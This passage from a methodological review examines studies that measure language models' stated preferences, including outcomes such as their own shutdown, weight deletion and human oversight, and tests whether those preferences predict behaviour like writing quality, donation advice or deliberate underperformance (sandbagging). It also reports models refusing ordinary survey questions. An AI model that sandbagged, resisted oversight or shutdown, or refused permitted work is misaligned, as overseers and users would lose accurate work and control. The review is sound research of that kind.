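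Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine models play a short game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its stated goal is to get as many as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, and in another, picking 2 also brings a moment of pleasure. The researchers graded the intensity either in numbers from 1 to 10 or in eight verbal steps starting at "extremely mild", and asked each question 50 times. They looked for a trade-off, where most answers switch away from the highest score once the pain or pleasure is intense enough.

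Four of the nine models made at least one trade-off, but whether they did often depended on the scale. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain on the numerical scale but made no clear trade-off on the verbal one. Only Cohere's Command R+ made trade-offs in all four versions, but it seems to have misread the verbal scale, because it avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the points when the pain was "excruciating".

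In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with six outcomes that could apply to an AI system. The five penalties were less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion and human oversight, and the one reward was free time. They tested eight models on each outcome, with 50 answers at each of eleven intensities. Choices depended significantly on intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome. By their criteria, though, only five combinations (10.4 per cent) showed a coherent preference, and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed no trade-off.

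Those percentages depend heavily on the criteria. A model's answers count as coherent only if the share that maximises points moves in one direction across all eleven levels. If a model's true share fell smoothly from 100 per cent to zero, ten points at a time, sampling noise with 50 answers per level would produce at least one reversal more than half the time, and the criteria would then class the curve as unstable. GPT-4o's answers on capability restriction varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, yet Mikaelson and colleagues count them as a weak trade-off.

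A finding of "no trade-off" is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 never varied its choice when the penalty was less computing power or restricted capabilities. A model that always takes the points, as the prompt instructs, has a clear priority, and it might switch if the penalties were larger than those tested.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they would like to discuss with what they chose to read. They built a virtual environment of four rooms, each with 20 letters. The letters in one room, the preferred room, matched the model's stated interests. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In some sessions the preferred room cost the most coins to enter, and in others the room with criticism paid the most. The table gives the average number of letters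 read per session, first from the preferred room and then from the room with criticism.

| Model | Free choice | Preferred room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

The topics that models said they preferred matched the topics they chose well for Opus 4, matched for Sonnet 4 until money was involved, and barely matched for Sonnet 3.7. Each result averages only ten sessions, and the two Sonnet models often got stuck in loops, so small differences mean little. The prompts never explained what the coins were for, which makes a preference for coins hard to interpret. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire on wellbeing and found that irrelevant instructions, such as to add a flower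 emoji after every word, generally changed the answers.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* stays closest to the method of Mazeika and colleagues. It uses forced choices between 50 outcomes but sets each choice within one of four tasks, which are writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth condition has no task. Across five models, the rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. Agreement was lower within topics. For outcomes about human lives, the two least similar contexts correlated at 0.71 on average across the models. Seven of these outcomes were each about preventing one death in a different world region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of the seven when the task was a school essay, above two when it was a video blog script, and above none in the other three conditions.

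The study also divides one outcome's utility by another's and compares this ratio across five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise alone would produce some gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates, so this figure needs to be compared with the gap found in repeated runs of a single context.

### Changing only the instrument

These studies used different models, outcomes and questions, so a reader can't tell which difference caused the disagreement. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models through five instruments. The outcomes all concern the treatment of AI systems and include shutdown, deletion of a model's weights, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight.

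| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the state of the world it prefers | Utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it will pick | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Plays the points game, with intensity in numbers | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Plays the points game, with intensity in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
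| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

The wording of the forced choice comes from Mazeika and colleagues, the wording of the numerical ramp from Mikaelson and colleagues, and most of the wording of the verbal ramp from Keeling and colleagues. Hung ran each instrument five times on each model, collecting 11,400 answers that should have produced 3,000 scores (8 models × 5 instruments × 15 outcomes × 5 repeats). Because the instruments use different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common mean and spread. The results therefore compare how a model orders the outcomes, but not how strongly it favours one over another.

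### Dividing up the variance

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which divides the variance in scores among its possible sources. If weight deletion scores low for every model on every instrument, that adds to the variance for outcomes. If it scores low for every model but only on the forced choice, that adds to the variance for the combination of instrument and outcome. A model's own preference is the part of its scores that differs from other models' and stays the same when the instrument changes.

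The calculation requires a score for every combination. Three models had gaps, so the results below describe the other five.

| Source | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An ordering common to all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | An ordering common to all models on one instrument | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | A model's own ordering, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
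| Model × instrument × outcome | A model's own ordering on one instrument only | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two rows describe what is specific to a model. The instrument share is the part of this that changes with the instrument:

instrument share = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So about 88 per cent of what appears to distinguish one model's preferences from another's depends on how the researcher asks.

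To find the null floor for the 0.876, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences behind all five instruments. The share still averaged 0.278, because the instruments differ in precision, and its 95th percentile was 0.365. The real figure is far above even the highest simulated value, 0.442. It also stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the verbal scale fitted badly.

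The same components give the generalisability coefficient, which is the share of variance in the measured differences between models' orderings that would carry over to a new set of instruments and repeats. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-specific part by 5, and averaging over five repeats of each divides the residual by 25:

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

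With one instrument and one repeat, no error averages out and G falls to 0.051. Repeating the same question helps only a little. Even unlimited repeats with one instrument would remove only the residual, raising G to 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.124. Doubling the repeats in Hung's design would raise G from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

By this formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. This is a rough projection because it assumes that new instruments would resemble the five in the study, and it depends heavily on the model × outcome variance, the smallest component in the table. If the true variance were twice the estimate, about 19 instruments would be enough.

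Hung's coefficient also answers a narrower question than it may seem to. It concerns differences between models and leaves out any ordering they share. But someone who claims that a particular model would rather lose computing power than its memory doesn't need other models to disagree. For one model's whole ranking, the outcome variance counts as part of the preference and the instrument × outcome variance counts as error:

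G (whole ranking) = (0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

With one instrument and one repeat, this becomes 0.21. A ranking from a single instrument is therefore a poor guide to the results from other instruments, but a better one than 0.051 implies.

### Instruments that ask nearly the same question

Hung also averaged the scores over all eight models and correlated the instruments with each other. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps at 0.86. The two pairs did not agree with each other. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

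Asking a model to predict its choice adds almost no information to asking it to choose, because the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.99. A study that used both methods would therefore appear to confirm its result. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have little in common, as with a forced choice and a ramp.

The two families may disagree because they measure different things, in which case neither need be faulty. A forced choice compares two outcomes directly, but a ramp sets each outcome against points that the prompt tells the model to maximise. How soon the model stops taking the points depends partly on how strictly it follows that instruction, which could vary with the outcome. For example, training may have taught it to accept human oversight whatever it loses by doing so.

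The negative correlation is less secure. Hung had to write the verbal ramp's wording for attractive outcomes, and acknowledges that getting its direction wrong could have made the correlation negative. A reversal of the whole ramp seems unlikely, since it would also turn the agreement between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86, but an error affecting only the attractive outcomes is still possible.

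Hung then calculated G for each outcome separately. Only human oversight (0.894) passed 0.80, the level researchers conventionally require for decisions about individual cases. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) came close. Weight deletion, less computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations all scored zero.

A high value here means that models differ consistently in how they rank an outcome, but it doesn't show that they favour it. A zero might mean that the models all agree or that their differences change with the instrument. For weight deletion, the differences changed with the instrument, since this outcome had by far the largest model-by-instrument variance (0.683). Each estimate compares only five models, and the highest of 15 noisy estimates will usually be too high, so the result for oversight needs replication.

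Hung's study is a single-author preprint from a research sprint in August 2026, and its answers came from a 102-minute run. Hung fixed the main analysis rules beforehand, but in the project's own repository rather than with a third party. Hung never built a planned sixth instrument, in which the model would have acted in a simulated task. For these five models, the finding that the instrument matters a great deal is well supported, but the exact share is not.

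### Refusals and other unusable answers

Replies that fit no category are also results, and their number depends on both the model and the question. Hung classified every reply before scoring it.

| Model | Usable | Refused | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
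| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% |

A malformed reply is one from which the program can't extract an answer. The length limit also cut off 32.4 per cent of Hermes's replies. The instrument also affected how many answers were usable. Hung obtained usable answers to 92.3 per cent of questions on the verbal ramp but only 71.9 per cent of questions that asked for an exchange rate, where 8.6 per cent of replies were refusals.

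Analysing only the usable answers assumes that the missing ones would have split the same way. Suppose a model picks X in 40 of 100 answers, picks Y in 10 and refuses 50 times. Dropping the refusals gives X a share of 80 per cent. If the model had answered every time, the share could have been anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Reporting that range shows how much the result depends on the assumption. The problem is worse when refusals cluster on certain options. If a model declines most questions about its own deletion, its estimated utility for deletion will be based on the few wordings it answered.

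Dropping whole models changes which models a result describes. Hung lost 5.3 per cent of the scores, but the calculation needs complete data, so three of the eight models had to be dropped. One of them, Llama, was missing only about five of its 375 scores (calculated by subtraction). A statistical method that allows missing scores would have kept it. Tagliabue and Dung left out most of the models they tried for their questionnaire because many commercial ones declined to answer up to 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Their results therefore describe models whose training didn't discourage them from answering questions about themselves.

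Counting refusals as choices can create a preference that isn't there. Keeling and colleagues sorted each reply into points-maximising or not, and put refusals in the second group. On the verbal pleasure scale, Claude 3 Opus then appeared to give up more points as the pleasure grew. But it refused 39 of 50 times for "intense" pleasure, 48 times for "very intense" and all 50 times for "extremely intense", and in some refusals it said that the choice might endorse addictive behaviour. Much of the apparent attraction to pleasure therefore came from refusals, which readers can see because Keeling and colleagues report the refusal counts separately.

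Some answers can be scored but carry no information. When Hung asked for exchange rates, Claude answered zero on every item that could be scored, and Gemini did so on 96 per cent. A constant answer may be a refusal expressed as a number, and it doesn't rank the items. Rescaling then exaggerates Gemini's few other answers by stretching them until they have the same spread as a full set of preferences. The instrument share is still at least 0.813 without the exchange-rate instrument, so these answers didn't produce Hung's main result.

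The scoring rule can also cause missing scores. If the model never switches during a ramp, a logistic curve fitted to that ramp has no switching point, and Hung would have lost 30 per cent of the scores this way. The main analysis kept most of them by instead estimating the switching point from an average over the levels.

Missing answers also add noise to the scores that remain. Hermes and Llama share base weights and differ only in later training, so Hung compared them to see whether that training shapes preferences. Their rankings correlated at 0.05. But Hermes's ranking correlated at no more than 0.26 with any other model's, so it may be mostly noise.

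### Allowing a neutral answer

*Mind the Gap* compares two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking comes from the model's answers about which of two values should take priority. The second ranking comes from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action serves different values. The study then repeats the comparison with two neutral answers allowed, "both options are equal" and "it depends", to measure how much leaving them out affects the result.

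When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation for most models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it rose to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

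The study ranks values using only the non-neutral answers, so the rise is consistent with the idea that forced answers to close questions add noise to a ranking. But models answered 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract questions neutrally, so the improved rankings leave out about half of the comparisons or more. Some models also answered nearly every dilemma neutrally, which left too few choices to rank, so the fall isn't evidence of conflicting preferences. The neutral answers were always listed third and fourth, and position bias may explain part of their popularity. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt didn't reliably raise the correlation, and lowered it for the Claude models.

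Researchers don't have to discard neutral answers. An extended Bradley-Terry model treats them as a third outcome:

P(neutral) = ν / (ν + exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2))

Here δ is the difference between the two utilities and ν measures how readily the model gives a neutral answer. With ν = 2, the model is neutral 50 per cent of the time when the utilities are equal, 39 per cent when they differ by 2 and 21 per cent when they differ by 4. The fit can then use every answer, including the neutral ones. If the neutral share doesn't fall as the difference grows, neutrality is probably a general tendency of the model and not a sign that the options are close in utility.

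### A single letter or a written answer

Instead of having the model write an answer, some studies compare the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply. This takes little compute and removes sampling noise, but it can hide a refusal. If the probabilities are 2 per cent for A, 1 per cent for B and 97 per cent for words that would begin a refusal, the comparison gives A a share of 67 per cent. Researchers who use this method should therefore also report the total probability of the permitted answers.

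There is little direct evidence on whether models make the same choices when they reason first as when they answer immediately. In the main experiments of *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, models reason for up to 768 tokens before they choose. The study repeated both experiments with single-token answers and found the same qualitative patterns. That supports its conclusion that context matters, but it doesn't show how often a given pair has the same winner under both methods. Won and colleagues found that enabling reasoning changed how many dilemmas a model locked on, which suggests that some winners would change. A researcher can measure this by running a few hundred pairs both ways and comparing how often the winners match with how often they match between two runs of the same method.

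The form of a written answer can matter too. *Randomness, Not Representation* gave five models 180 opinion questions and varied whether the options ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option, neither of which changes what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A finding that a model's opinions are closest to those of one country could therefore come from the layout of the options.

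### Can a preference depend on the context?

A preference can depend on circumstances and still be real, so disagreement between two ways of asking doesn't necessarily count against a measurement. Someone may like quiet music at work and loud music at a party, and a survey done in both places would show a consistent pattern. Keeling and colleagues make a similar argument about their game. They expect a model's representations of pain and pleasure to be fragmented and to appear only in some prompts, so they don't take a trade-off that disappears on another scale as proof that the model lacks them.

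*LLMs Contain Multitudes* offers evidence that the effects of context follow a pattern. In a separate experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's answers in 22 of 60 tests (37 per cent). Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10 per cent), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer countries more when they had no task.

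A regular pattern rules out random noise, but artefacts can be regular as well. A position-locked model is perfectly repeatable, and the largest component that Hung found apart from the residual was an effect of the instrument common to all models. Separating a real but conditional preference from an artefact takes further tests:

- **Relevance.** The audience of a text is a possible reason to choose differently, whereas the order of the options or a reply in digits is not. If irrelevant changes shift the answers as much as a change of context does, the context effect has little claim to be a preference.
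- **New cases.** An effect of writing for a newspaper should reappear when the researcher describes that task in other words, and it should predict choices between options that played no part in finding it.
- **Imitation.** A model might choose what it expects a typical Reddit user to write. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* doesn't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. One test would be to ask the model, outside the task, what such a user would choose. If those predictions account for the whole shift, imitation is the simpler explanation.
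- **Agreement within each context.** The researcher uses several unlike instruments in every context. If they agree within each context but the rankings differ between contexts, the preference is conditional. If they disagree even when the context stays the same, the differences come from the instruments.

Nobody has yet published results from the last test on a common set of models and outcomes. Hung used a single context, and the preference results in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* all come from choices between two options.

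## Does the measured preference predict what the model does elsewhere?

To find out whether a measured preference affects anything else the model does, a researcher has to give the model a different task, such as writing an essay or advising a user, and check whether the utilities predict how it behaves. Held-out accuracy shows only that a fitted ranking predicts more answers of the same kind, and agreement between instruments shows only that the ranking doesn't depend on one kind of question.

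If a researcher claims only that a model picks one country's citizens over another's in forced choices, more forced choices are the right test, and there is no need to check other behaviour. Claims about a model's goals do need evidence from other behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences influence how it performs. The same applies to the claim that a model gives some users worse help because it dislikes what they are working for.

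### Offering a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman) tested whether preferred outcomes act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities for seven models in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and enacting political policies. All 28 fits passed a threshold of 0.85 for held-out accuracy, and the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

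The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For every comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models judged which text was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the outcomes. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in all.

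The first row of the table is the main result. The other rows come from further experiments with the same tasks and judging procedure. Win rates exclude ties, and the last column shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and task had a statistically clear effect.

| First text against second text | Win rate of the first | 95% interval | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 |
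| Instruction to try hard against no instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | – |
| Preferred outcome against the ordinary prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% | 1 |

Preferred outcomes had no detectable effect on average. This could mean that the preferences don't affect the writing, or that the test would have missed an effect. A positive control, a manipulation known to have an effect, helps distinguish these explanations. For their control, Zhou and Ackerman used two prompts that promised the same good outcome, a treatment at a children's hospital, and ended one with an instruction to use as much care and effort as possible. The large effect in the second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Some of this effect may be due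 to length, since the instruction made the failure reports 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But another model also rated the texts written with the instruction higher on qualities such as depth of argument, after an adjustment for length.

The experiment with harmful outcomes shows that the models respond to the promised outcome, which the effort instruction doesn't show. When the sponsor would fund something like research on biological weapons, the texts were worse than when the prompt mentioned no outcome, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

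Positive controls also show which null results to ignore. In an online account of the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, Ackerman reports that a similar instruction to try harder did not raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. On the programming test, LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7 per cent of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent for a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent when no outcome was offered. Since telling the models to try harder doesn't raise these scores, their failure to score higher for preferred outcomes is little evidence about their preferences.

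A positive control with a large effect doesn't guarantee that a test can detect a small one. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons had a winner, or about 138 for each combination of model and task. After the correction for 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 64 per cent to count as a clear effect, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of no effect. The overall average is more precise. The upper end of its interval is 53.6 per cent, 3.6 points above an even split, whereas the effort instruction produced a rate 26.8 points above. Preferred outcomes could therefore have an effect up to about 13 per cent as large as the instruction's.

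There are small hints of such an effect. The win rate for grant abstracts was 53.8 per cent, with an interval from 49.5 to 58.3, and abstracts written for preferred outcomes were about five words longer. But Zhou and Ackerman found that no difference in text features remained significant after they corrected for the number tested. Larger utility gaps didn't reliably raise the win rate either. Each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.

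### Would a preference have to change the quality of the work?

A model could prefer an outcome but write no better when its writing could help bring that outcome about, for instance because it always tries its best. Similarly, a surgeon may care more about one patient than another and still operate equally well on both. In that case, the writing test would show only that the preference doesn't make the model try harder, and the preference might still affect other behaviour.

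A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires* raised the simplest version of this objection, that the models might already be writing as well as they can. Ackerman replied that the effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt, while preferred outcomes did no better than it. The models therefore could have written better for the outcomes they preferred.

This reply is less convincing if "its best" means the best response to what the user asked for. Developers train models to satisfy requests. An instruction to try harder changes the request, but a promised outcome doesn't, so a model could meet the same standard whichever outcome it was promised. The reader suggested testing models before they receive this training. Ackerman knew of no such experiments on those models and saw no reason to expect them to act on their preferences more.

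The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would fund anything. Ackerman answered that the models rarely expressed suspicion in runs that allowed written reasoning, and that harmful outcomes changed their writing in the same kind of prompt. That change is weak evidence that the models believed the offer, because a model trained to avoid helping with weapons might hold back even if it thought the offer was fictional.

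Disliked outcomes may affect the quality of a model's writing more than liked ones do. In the 10 per cent of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time. Ackerman traces this to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse texts for the policies they ranked lowest, as they did for harmful outcomes. Either low utility or trained caution about harm could explain the worse texts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fitting utilities to harmful and ordinary outcomes together, then checking whether harmless outcomes with equally low utilities also reduce quality.

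Ackerman concludes that preferences found by forced choice are probably not a safety concern, even when they look misaligned. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence from writing quality. A model that ranks some countries' citizens below others could write equally good essays for both groups and still recommend that a charity spend its money on the group it ranks higher.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

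Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested advice of this kind. They showed five unnamed frontier models every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which had the most positive impact on the world. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings that the models produced in a single list. Alphabetical order could not explain the rankings, since their correlation with it was below 0.1.

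In separate conversations, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to donate it to. The models often refused, so the researchers started each reply with words agreeing to the request. They then repeated the experiment without those words and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100.

The researchers also gave the model BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win a prize, which the user would donate to a named recipient. The table gives the correlation between each behaviour and the model's ranking. A positive number means the model treated preferred recipients better, with more recommendations, fewer refusals or more correct answers.

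| Model | Donation advice | Willingness to advise | Accuracy on BoolQ | Willingness to answer BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Measured preferences correlate almost perfectly with donation advice, but the two questions are very similar, since a model that says one charity does more good than another will naturally recommend giving to it. In another version, users asked how to divide $100,000 and told the model to give more to the more useful recipients, and the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91. These results look more like two measures of the same preference agreeing than like a preference predicting a different behaviour. They still matter to users, who may not know how the model ranks charities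 when they ask for advice.

Refusals are a more distinct behaviour, and all five models needed more attempts to give advice about recipients they ranked low. The effect was larger when both recipients ranked low. This may be partly because a model declines to endorse either recipient when it sees little good in them, which is one explanation the models gave.

The correlations for accuracy make the effect look bigger than it was. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions in 9,427. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, while Model D tended to be less accurate for them. Model D's result missed the preset significance threshold on this set of questions but passed it on a second set. Slama and colleagues had decided beforehand that an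 effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

They also tried longer tasks that required tools, from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. They found no significant difference in scores between each model's five favourite recipients and its five least favourite. But the test was too weak to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. If about half of all attempts succeed, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points on GAIA, with 2,650 attempts per model, and about ten on Cybench, with 800. The experiment also had no positive control, so it doesn't show that any prompt could have changed the models' scores.

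Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may outweigh preferences when a model is doing a task for a user. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned in training that shape opinions without guiding action. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could reappear in models with less helpfulness training or in tasks where it is unclear what would help. The second gives no reason to expect this. Slama and colleagues also clarify in a revised summary that the study didn't measure sandbagging directly.

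### Choosing a task and then doing it

Another approach is to have the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers write A or B on the first line of the reply and then start on the task they chose. The options were Quora questions, professional tasks from 44 occupations, or a shorter and a longer version of the same exercise.

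In the last of these experiments, the models chose between producing n and 2n items, with n ranging from 5 to 80 for most exercises. Three exercises were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. A model that only preferred shorter outputs would pick the shorter version equally often for both kinds, so Wang and colleagues compared how often models picked it for tedious and creative exercises at similar output lengths. The difference increased with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine models that always reason before they answer and 0.58 among nine that never do, though the second correlation was not statistically significant.

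Position bias remained even when models had to do the task they chose. On professional tasks, the fitted position intercept was 0.1 in log-odds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option among Quora questions and the first among professional tasks. The average size of the intercept on professional tasks was 2.4 for models that never reason and 0.6 for the rest.

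Wang and colleagues removed position bias from their rankings of questions and professional tasks, but did not include a position term in the curves for the n and 2n exercise. They randomised the order of the options, so a model that always chose the same position would pick the shorter version about half the time for both tedious and creative exercises, and would appear to have no aversion to tedium. Some of the differences between models could therefore be due to differences in position bias.

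The models agreed more about types of question (median correlation between two models: 0.79) than about sectors of the economy (0.53). Most favoured explaining concepts over making ethical judgments or recommending products, and scientific and technical work over real estate. This agreement suggests that the rankings aren't just noise, but it doesn't show why the models choose as they do. They may agree because they were trained similarly, or because they respond in the same way to some feature of the prompts, such as how well written they are.

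One result does link choices to behaviour elsewhere. The researchers let the models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that could have prompted those texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the types that people had asked on Quora. What models write freely therefore helps predict which questions they choose to answer. But a language model wrote the preferred questions and people wrote the Quora ones, so the models might have been responding to style. Repeating the comparison with human-written questions on the same subjects as the invented ones would test this.

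### Does having to do the task make the choice more valid?

If researchers want to know which tasks a model would take on when it can choose, having it choose a task and then begin it is better than asking about a hypothetical choice, because the measured choice is then very close to the behaviour they want to predict. This improves criterion validity.

Economists pay people according to their choices to give them a reason to answer truthfully. Wang and colleagues think the work that follows a model's choice plays a similar role. But payment changes people's answers because they care about money, and the experiment is meant to test whether the model cares about the work. A model that doesn't reason also has to write the letter for its choice before doing any of the task, and it might write the same letter if no work followed.

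Running the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the work would show how much the requirement matters. If the rankings from the two versions agreed as closely as those from two runs of the same version, the requirement would have added little. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens to save money. This doesn't affect the choice, because the model couldn't know about the limit in advance, but it prevented the study from measuring whether models did better work on the tasks they preferred.

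A choice between two different tasks can also reflect expected success. In reply to a comment on *Do LLMs Have Desires*, Ackerman points out that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. Such choices could then predict performance without motivating the model to do better. The writing experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the outcome.

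### Predicting decisions under uncertainty

Preferences alone don't determine most decisions, which also depend on what the model believes. Someone who takes an umbrella might hate getting wet or just be certain of rain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two in four simplified medical problems. They asked each model for the probability p that a patient had a disease, and separately whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs are

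diagnose: c_FP · (1 − p)

rule out: c_FN · p

defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed disease and c_defer the cost of deferring. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. Ruling the disease out is then cheapest when p is below 12.5 per cent, diagnosing it is cheapest above 50 per cent, and deferring is cheapest in between. The researchers worked backwards and found the costs that best explained the model's decisions, given its stated probabilities and some random variation. They also asked each model what costs it used. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs matched.

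| Model | Costs fitted to decisions | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs were barely better than the costs the model stated for each case. Some models deferred almost every time, so always predicting "defer" might also do well. Still, the gaps for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1 are large enough to show that their stated costs described their decisions poorly.

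Predicting how the decisions would change under a new prompt was a harder test. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the predicted improvement in the models' decisions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. When they supplied accurate probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26. Refitting the costs to the decisions made under the new prompts raised these correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but those are the same decisions the costs are supposed to predict. The refitted costs do help explain the failure. Seeing a probability made the models defer less, as if deferring had become more costly, so preferences measured without a probability in the prompt no longer applied.

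In games with several rounds, choices also depend on planning, because a player may accept a worse result now for a better one later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by predicting only the final round, using preferences fitted to separate questions. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

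### Which behaviours have measured preferences predicted?

Measured preferences have predicted behavior best when the new task requires another judgment about the same options. They predicted both donation advice and refusals to give it in all five models that Slama and colleagues tested. Fitted utilities also predicted many of the open-ended answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected. But the link can be weak even for recommendations, as in Jee and Shaw's film study.

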